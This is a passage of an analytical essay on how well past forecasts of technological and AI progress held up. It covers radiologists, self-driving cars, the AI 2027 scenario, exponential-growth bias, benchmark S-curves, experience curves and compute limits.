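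Other sources also report strong demand for radiologists, though some of their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. According to Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, radiologists earned about $571,000 a year by 2025, and thousands of posts were vacant. Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports that their number should grow by at least 26 percent over the next three decades. That is less than 1 percent a year, and projecting that far ahead also means forecasting AI. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, notes that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, but they operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

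Hinton has since said that he meant one task, not the whole profession, according to Al Bayan. That narrower claim was closer to the truth. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that for emergency images of the chest, bones and joints, AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist, though worse than a specialist. But Hinton's advice was still wrong, because whether to train radiologists depends on the whole job. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would be even shorter of radiologists today.

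Even an AI that reads scans better than a radiologist may not replace one. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University imagines an AI that finds 95 percent of the nodules in lung scans and radiologists who find 90 percent. If their mistakes were independent, a radiologist would catch 90 percent of what the AI missed, and together they would find 99.5 percent. Both would tend to miss the faintest nodules, so the gain would be smaller, but a hospital would still have a reason to use both. Radiologists also weigh a patient's history and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and European law requires them to supervise the AI. AI has also made scans better, which has led doctors to order more of them.

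### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for self-driving cars. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it started in Austin, Texas, with a few cars and a Tesla employee in each. Fortune (2025) reported that only people Tesla had invited could order a ride, many of them fans with large online followings. Traders on a prediction market gave less than a one-in-three chance that the company would open the service to all Austin residents in July.

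Musk was selling cars partly on the promise that they would soon drive themselves, so his forecasts were also advertising. But many companies less prone to bold promises missed their deadlines too. A score of 99.9 percent would count as solving most benchmarks, but a car that handles 99.9 percent of miles without help still needs help every thousand miles, or about once a month for a typical American driver.

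In 2010, the journalist Timothy Lee and his friend Ryan Avent bet on the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026. The outcome of such bets depends heavily on their wording. Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers since 2020, so someone who bet in 2010 that driverless taxis would exist by 2026 would have won, while someone who bet that most people would have stopped driving by then would have lost.

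### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. It is a better test of optimism than most forecasts because it makes many numerical predictions with dates, and its authors have graded it themselves.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the final stage of the scenario, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's worst benchmark prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. It had predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the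 predicted gain. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65 percent figure depends on judgment calls. The authors averaged over categories of prediction. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was rising at 66 percent of the pace shown in the authors' original graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a later version that corrected an error. In August the authors raised their overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

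AI Futures Project's forecasts for AGI have moved both earlier and later. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was an even chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
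| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the dates moved later, newspapers reported that the forecasters were backing down. Some of the reports compared different kinds of estimates. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland had called 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but both put more than half of the probability on later years. Over the following nine months, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later by about three years and Lifland's by about four, which is small compared with the decades by which both had already shortened their forecasts.

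The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) cites the rapid rise in METR's time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents as reasons. A much larger change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI the soonest of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029.

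Their main reason was METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. The speed-up due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 means actual progress is five months ahead of their scenario. In their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

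Both numbers in the formula are uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. At 1.1, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1.08. Outsiders can't check the figure of 80 percent, because Anthropic removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change.

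By late 2026, informed people disagreed about whether AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario or behind it. Zvi agrees that progress is several months ahead and was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising. Naam, who found a large gap between METR's chart and data from inside AI companies, calculates that *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress if that length doubles every four months.

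Naam asks how often agents complete the work that researchers give them, while the other verdict concerns how fast models are improving. Agents could speed up research considerably while failing at many long tasks, if people step in to correct them. But progress is behind the scenario on METR's scale as well. The scenario's own calculations implied a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and in November METR reported about one working week for the best models. At the current doubling time, closing that threefold gap would take around six months. The claim that reality is ahead of schedule therefore rests mostly on one estimate of how much AI is accelerating research, and the scenario's most important predictions are not due until 2027.

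Anthropic has predicted that what it calls powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company credit for making a prediction at all, but put the chance of it coming true at about 6 percent.

### Jobs, machines and test scores

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue won in 1997 |
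| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will do any human work | 1985 | Not yet |
| McCarthy and others, 1968: a program will beat Levy | 1978 | Deep Thought won in 1989 |
| Attributed to Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | About equal on some images, and demand for radiologists rose |
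| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself across the US | End of 2017 | Did not happen |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service for invited riders in 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |

In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected too much when they predicted that AI would take over a job, operate in the physical world or spread through society. Hinton and Musk both made this mistake. Forecasters have mostly expected too little when they predicted test scores, including results on MATH, MMLU and the mathematical olympiad. *AI 2027* partly fits the pattern, since its authors say that their largest error was to overestimate public attention to AI, which AI Digest's respondents also overestimated. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a model can raise a test score just by doing well on the questions in front of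 it. To take over a job, it has to cope with rare cases, and employers, regulators and customers have to accept it.

The pattern doesn't hold for older forecasts or for every recent benchmark. Chess and theorem proving are much like tests, with clear rules and results that anyone can check, yet Simon and Newell's forecasts for both were about 30 years too early. More recently, *AI 2027* and AI Digest's respondents both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so benchmark forecasts can be too high even when progress is rapid.

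Forecasters have expected both too little and too much of self-driving cars. In 2004 Levy and Murnane underestimated what machine learning could do when they thought that computers could not make a left turn across traffic. In 2016 Musk thought that computers could drive across a continent within about a year, but he underestimated how long it takes to make a system reliable enough to sell.

Revenue is the hardest exception to explain. Companies pay for AI mainly when they have found a use for it, so forecasters who overestimate how fast AI spreads should also overestimate revenue. Instead, respondents to the 2025 survey predicted about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, and even *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. One way to reconcile this with the radiologists is that customers have bought AI mostly to help people do their work, which can bring in a lot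 of money without eliminating jobs.

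## Does a record of wrong skeptics mean the next skeptic is wrong?

Past errors by AI skeptics make another error likely only if whatever caused them still applies. If people consistently underestimate exponential growth, for example, raising most skeptical forecasts would improve them. If each skeptic was wrong for a different reason, their record is a much poorer guide to whether the next one is wrong.

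### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition alone. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives an example. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980. In the 1975 study, 90 percent of the subjects gave less than half the correct value.

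Wagenaar and Sagaria found a simple formula that described the answers. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and α is a constant that varies from person to person. For most subjects β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example b is 1. If α is also 1, someone who sees the numbers multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and predicts about 400 for 1980. Someone who sees the graph predicts about 180. Longer series did not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

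Students did better when Timmers and Wagenaar showed them numbers that fell exponentially instead of rising. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers. People may therefore find it easier to follow the falling price of AI than the rising length of the tasks it can do, though that is a guess.

In March 2020, prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, Schonger and Sele told 227 Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections and asked how many it would have in 30 days (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). None of the students were studying mathematics, science or engineering. Some were told the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

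| What students were told | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent growth a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26 percent growth a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

At least 83 percent of the students in each group expected the other participants to answer too low, yet the median answers to the fast-growth question were still far too low. Training may not prevent the error either, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that it occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. People also misremember past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants who estimated the number of cases on each of the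 previous five days understated the growth by an average of 46 percent.

These experiments show that the bias is real and common. They are weaker evidence that it explains mistakes about chips or AI, because people usually describe those trends in the ways that reduce the bias. Moore's law and METR's time horizon both come with a doubling time. In the Swiss experiment, students who heard that infections doubled every eight days had to project 3.75 doublings, and their median answer was slightly too high. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, a one-year forecast involves only 2.8 doublings. The bias should matter more for forecasts that span ten doublings or more.

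Charts of these trends also tend to use logarithmic scales, on which exponential growth is a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people's predictions were much too low on an ordinary scale but close to correct on a logarithmic one.

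Professional forecasters can also calculate exponential growth rather than rely on intuition, and some of their errors don't look like this bias. The LEAP panel's experts, for example, expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030. Someone blind to exponential growth would have extended the experts' own forecast for 2026 by the same number of hours each month and predicted eight hours in 2028. The experts must have expected progress to slow, which is a judgment about AI rather than a failure to understand doubling.

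### Present systems and S-shaped scores

Another common explanation is anchoring, or starting from a familiar number or example and adjusting too little. Many of the mistaken forecasts fit this pattern. Lithography experts treated the lenses of the 1970s as nearly the best possible. Hypermind's forecasters expected the record on the MATH benchmark to rise only slightly, but it jumped. Daniel Litt has said he inferred too much from what the models of 2025 could not do.

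Litt's account of his own reasoning is good evidence of anchoring in his case. For the other forecasters, anchoring is a guess made after the fact, and it fits almost any forecast that turned out too low. Forecasters also sometimes expect far too much change, as they did when predicting the price of renewable hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air.

Benchmark scores cause a different problem, because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this shape to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

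score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent.

Suppose models improve at a steady rate, so that α(C − D) rises by 2 each year, from −4 to 4. Their scores are then 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the first two scores predicts 22 percent for the third year, when the actual score is 50. One who extends a line through the third and fourth scores predicts 126 percent for the fifth. Even when models improve steadily, straight-line forecasts are therefore too low when a benchmark is new and too high when it is nearly saturated.

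The S shape has decent support. The curve that Ho and colleagues fitted matched actual scores fairly well on benchmarks where many models had been tested. An S shape could also explain why forecasters expected too little on MATH in 2022, when scores were low, and too much on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, when scores were already above 70 percent. But nobody recorded how the forecasters reached their numbers, and two benchmarks are weak evidence of a pattern. A smooth curve also would not have predicted the one-day jump in the MATH record.

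Even researchers who know about the curve face this problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on those benchmarks, so most of the data come from the flat part of the curve, where scores on a very hard test look much like scores on a moderately hard one.

### What a false alarm is worth

Even if nobody knows why skeptics were wrong, their record might seem to count against the next one. A simple calculation shows how little it may count. Suppose that a trend has a 5 percent chance of ending each year. Skeptics announce the end in 90 percent of the years when the trend continues, and always in the year when it ends. If they announce the end this year, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

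(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.905 ≈ 0.055

In 1,000 such years, the trend would end in 50, and skeptics would announce the end in all 50. They would also announce it in 855 of the 950 years when the trend continued. Of their 905 announcements, 50 would be right.

The announcement raises the chance that the trend is ending from 5 percent to about 5.5 percent, so a listener loses almost nothing by ignoring it. But the original 5 percent chance recurs every year. The chance that the trend survives ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that it ends in that time. Forty false alarms make the next alarm uninformative, but they don't make the trend any less likely to end.

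An optimist who predicts every year that the trend will continue is no more informative, despite being right far more often.

The result changes if the skeptic is more selective. Imagine an analyst who announces the end in only 5 percent of the years when the trend continues, and in 60 percent of the years when it ends. When she makes an announcement, the probability that the trend is ending is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.39

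Her warning raises the risk almost eightfold, even though about six in ten of her warnings are false. Someone who dismissed her because she had been wrong more often than right would lose valuable information. The value of her warning depends on how much more often she gives one when the trend is about to end than when it isn't.

This is why judging skeptics as a group is misleading. If enough people comment on a technology, at least one of them will announce its end every year, and the group will have a terrible record however good its best members are. Dan Hutcheson defended Moore's law for decades before announcing that it was dead. His announcement resembles the selective analyst's, and other people's many false alarms are a poor reason to discount it.

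All the probabilities in these examples are invented. The most important is the 5 percent chance that the trend ends in a given year. Information about skeptics can't be used to estimate that chance, and the history of other technologies is a better source.

### Extrapolation across technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several forecasting rules on 10 to 39 years of cost data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum and beer. At each point in the record, they fitted every rule to the earlier years only and measured how far its forecasts were from the actual later costs.

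One rule was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = a × e^(−mt)

Another was Wright's law, or the experience curve, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of airplanes. It relates cost to x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = a × x^(−w)

Each time x doubles, cost falls by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, for instance, a doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80, a fall of 20 percent.

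Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law came close because cumulative production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) equals e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m equal to w × g. For example, if a product's cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts its cost by 20 percent, its cost falls by about 11 percent a year, and nobody can tell from those figures whether time or production is responsible.

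*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found that the two laws performed similarly, this time for 51 products and technologies. Its test even gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not know. The paper also cites studies with different results. One, from 2008, found Wright's law far better, and another found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

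If production stops growing exponentially, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, because each doubling of cumulative production will take longer, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. The historical data provide little evidence about which is right, because production of these technologies rarely fell by much. Extrapolating an AI trend over time involves the same uncertainty, because AI developers' spending has also grown exponentially.

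Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast their costs. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminum were among the most predictable products. One of the more complicated laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far off an extrapolation is likely to be. Their model is a random walk with drift:

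y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Each year's change starts from wherever the cost ended up the year before, so the cost does not return to its old trend line after a shock.

A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends that average τ years ahead. The expected squared error is

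K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each adds K² to the expected squared error, so τ of them add K² × τ. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ steps ahead multiplies that variance by τ². Shocks account for most of the expected squared error until τ exceeds m, after which most of it comes from the estimate of μ.

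Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15 for solar panels. With that value, the formula gives these typical errors, where 2 means the actual cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Error factor with 5 past changes | Error factor with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Solar panels had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, a rate that would cut their price to about a seventh in 20 years. A forecast of that drop is still useful if it may be off by a factor of 2.3. If it may be off by a factor of 4.5, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the price will fall, but not about how much.

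To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant tendency to be too high or too low. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Using more years of past data made forecasts more accurate, as expected if rates of improvement are fairly stable.

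Experts have sometimes done much worse. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. But extrapolation works better for some quantities than for others. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar production and projected that it would supply 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027, which it will not come close to doing. They had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

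### Extrapolating AI progress

These studies measured the cost of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar capacity. AI capability has no such unit, and most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Ho and colleagues get around this with a common scale, on which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues then checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the trend up to that point. They picked that date to make the test as unfavorable as possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, that month. The forecast for the next year was slightly too low, probably because of the arrival of such models. The small error supports extrapolation, though this is a single test over one year.

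Ho and colleagues estimated how their scale relates to METR's time horizon, and their trend implies that the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate, the best models would reach about 29 hours in November 2026, fifteen months later. METR reported a horizon of about a working week that month. The extrapolation was again somewhat low, but this is only a rough check because METR used new tasks.

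In both cases the trend had become steeper. Ho and colleagues estimate that the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method for detecting such changes is not very reliable, since it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time when they tested it on simulated data that had none. But METR's time horizons also began to rise faster around then, which makes a real change more likely. If the change was real, the earlier years pulled the estimate down, so Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records give better forecasts did not hold for AI in this period.

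Extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were too high. Extending the growth in training compute that OpenAI measured in 2018 would have given a forecast for 2023 that was thousands of times too high. A skeptic who said in 2018 that such growth could not last would have been right, even though AI kept improving quickly.

### Trends that lasted

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. Few people outside the industry have heard about the growth of silicon wafers, which Moore's colleague used to show how a trend from the same industry could lead to an absurd forecast. Looking only at famous trends makes trends in general seem more durable than they are, just as remembering mainly the skeptics who were wrong makes skeptics seem wrong more often than they are.

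Suppose 1,000 trends each have a 5 percent chance of ending every year. After 40 years, about 129 are still going. Each survivor has an impressive record, and skeptics have probably been wrong about it many times. Yet each still has a 5 percent chance of ending the next year, the same as at the start.

A trend's survival is evidence that it will continue only if some trends are more durable than others. Suppose half of trends have a 2 percent chance of ending each year and half have a 10 percent chance, for an average of 6 percent. After 40 years, nearly all the survivors are durable ones, and their average annual risk is down to 2.3 percent. After six years, many of the fragile trends are still going, and the average risk has fallen only to 5 percent. METR's original trend covered six years, so its survival doesn't justify as much confidence as the decades-long survival of Moore's law.

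The studies of many technologies also have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They decided which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Nagy and colleagues took whatever data they could find but required at least ten years without a gap, so a product that companies abandoned after three years would not be included.

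Still, these studies are the best reply to the objection that people extrapolate only from famous successes. They include polystyrene, electric ranges and Japanese beer, which nobody chose because of a celebrated trend. Some of the trends broke, and the results include the errors from those breaks. Leaving out technologies that weren't improving may also matter less than it seems. The price of coal has fluctuated about threefold over 150 years without any lasting trend, so a forecaster who extended its long-run average would have predicted little change and been roughly right.

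The reply is much stronger against a skeptic who doubts that the trend in METR's time horizon will hold next year than against one who doubts that it will hold until 2038. If the time horizon behaves like the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, then with six years of data, the typical forecast error would be about twice as large at three years as at one year, about three times as large at six years, and more than five times as large at twelve. These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so if one-year forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, six-year forecasts would be off by a factor of about 3.4.

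## How does AI differ from chips in what drives its progress?

Forecasters can use the record of other technologies for a first estimate of how long a trend will last, but to improve that estimate they have to look at what drives the trend. AI differs considerably from chips in this respect. Chipmakers followed a published timetable and increased their research effort slowly, whereas AI companies keep most of their methods secret, multiply their spending every year, and have begun using their own AI to do the research.

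### A published timetable

According to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*, chip companies planned and spent to keep Moore's law going, and Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, called the law a "shared optimism".

Companies had to coordinate to act on this optimism, because a new generation of chips requires new lenses, resists and test equipment at the same time, and different companies make them. A lens maker that is ready three years before everyone else has no customers. In the early 1990s the trade association of US chipmakers began publishing a roadmap to coordinate this work, and by the end of the decade it had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. In each edition, engineers from competing companies set out the dimensions and tolerances that chips would need over roughly the next fifteen years. They colored a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to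 meet it, so suppliers could see which problems to work on and how long they had.

The roadmap also turned a forecast into a target. A company planning to go more slowly could look up when its rivals would be selling denser chips. Some companies tried to beat the schedule. The 1994 edition put the 180-nanometer generation in 2001, but the 1997 edition moved it up to 1999.

AI companies' spending plans serve part of the same purpose. A company that commits to a huge data center gives chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand, which makes the next data center easier to build. In *Del auge de la IA al colapso económico*, the economist Ian Goldin puts the amount going into the expansion of AI at $2.4 trillion, much of it borrowed, and expects the boom to end in a crash. But a spending plan commits a company only to an amount of computing power, not to a date by which models must have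 particular capabilities.

AI companies also share much less than the chip industry, which published its roadmap to help everyone keep up. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November study of the company's research, its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

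If AI companies coordinate, it may be to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, he proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating globally. Chipmakers never had a comparable reason to hold back. The lack of a shared timetable and this pressure to slow down make AI progress somewhat less likely to continue at a steady rate than chip progress was. But competition pushes companies to move faster, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up in the same months that Amodei made his appeal.

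### Eighteen times the researchers

Moore's law looked steady from outside, but it took more and more work to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of chip density with the number of people working on it. They used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

To count researchers, they divided companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, density kept doubling about every two years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace.

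AI companies have increased their effort much faster than chipmakers. OpenAI grew from 52 employees in 2016 to about 770 in late 2023, doubling about every 1.8 years, though not all of them were researchers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that raises costs 18-fold in 3.3 years. The comparison is loose because researchers and training costs are different inputs, but it suggests how much faster AI companies are using up their room to grow.

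Returns to this effort also seem to be diminishing. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit has required more resources than the one before. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Moore's law continued for decades despite rising costs because the chip industry's revenue rose too. AI revenue has also grown fast. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualized growth rate of 81-fold. But Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that AI companies' revenue has leveled off far below what would justify their spending, and that this could lead to a market crash and large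 cuts. The leveling off is hard to reconcile with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passing $100 billion a year by July, unless growth stopped soon afterward. Still, Hanson is right about the gap between revenue and spending. Even $100 billion a year is small beside the $2.4 trillion that Goldin cites, although companies will spread that sum over several years.

Of the differences between AI and chips, this one is the clearest reason to doubt that AI progress will continue at its present rate for decades. Costs that more than double every year cannot keep growing for nearly as long as a research effort that doubles every ten years.

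### How long could compute keep growing?

Suppose that the largest training run today costs $3 billion and draws one gigawatt of power. Both numbers are invented, though they are roughly the right size. The time until such a run reaches a limit is

t = ln(limit / present level) / ln(g)

where g is the factor by which cost or power grows each year. If training compute doubles every five months, it grows 5.3-fold a year. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 1.4-fold, so the cost of the largest run rises 5.3/1.4, or about 3.7-fold, a year. The same calculation applies to power if chips become more energy-efficient at the same rate. The last column of the table instead uses the 2.4-fold yearly growth in cost that Cottier and colleagues measured.

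| Limit | Room to grow | Time at 3.7-fold a year | Time at 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts, about a tenth of average US electricity output | 50-fold | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| $300 billion, about 1 percent of US economic output | 100-fold | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |
| $3 trillion, about 10 percent of US economic output | 1,000-fold | 5.2 years | 7.9 years |

In this example, power runs out before money does. The exact limits also matter less than they might seem. If investors would pay ten times as much for a training run, the spending limit would come less than two years later in the faster case and less than three years later in the slower one. Companies could get more power by spreading a run across several countries, but ten times as much power would delay the power limit by the same amount.

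After reaching the limit, compute could keep growing only as fast as chips improved. If chips doubled in performance every two years, compute would grow by half a doubling a year instead of 2.4. Models' gains from larger training runs would then come about a fifth as fast, and even more slowly if chips keep improving less than they used to.

Part of this slowdown could come earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January estimates, predicted that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Without adding any compute, a company that spends 1 percent of its compute on a promising method can increase that amount tenfold, but one that already spends half can at most double it. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months rather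 than the earlier seven.

### Tests that change

A transistor counts as one component whether the chip was made in 1971 or 2026. AI researchers have no such unit, because they keep replacing and revising their tests. Costa (2026) planned to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support the forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* instead reports an audit of the data, using 62 AI systems and evidence published up to August 12.

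Predicting ability from training compute requires figures for both in the same systems. Fabricio Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of the 62 systems. All 35 systems with publicly released weights had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. The gaps are therefore not random and are largest for the newest and most capable models.

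Most of the evidence also comes from one organization, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 measurements (73 percent). Costa measured this concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gave 0.54. Two equal sources would give 0.5, so the record is about as varied as one with 1.85 equal sources (1/0.54). A flaw in METR's method would therefore affect most of the record.

Costa's results suggest that revising a test can change the measured rate of AI progress even when the models stay the same. He took the seven systems that METR had measured on both its original tasks and its January 2026 tasks, and fitted a line to the logarithms of their time horizons. The slope was 1.2 (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. A trend that doubled every 165 days on the old tasks would therefore double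 every 137 days on the new ones. METR reported 131 days, so the change of tasks could account for most of the difference between its two estimates.

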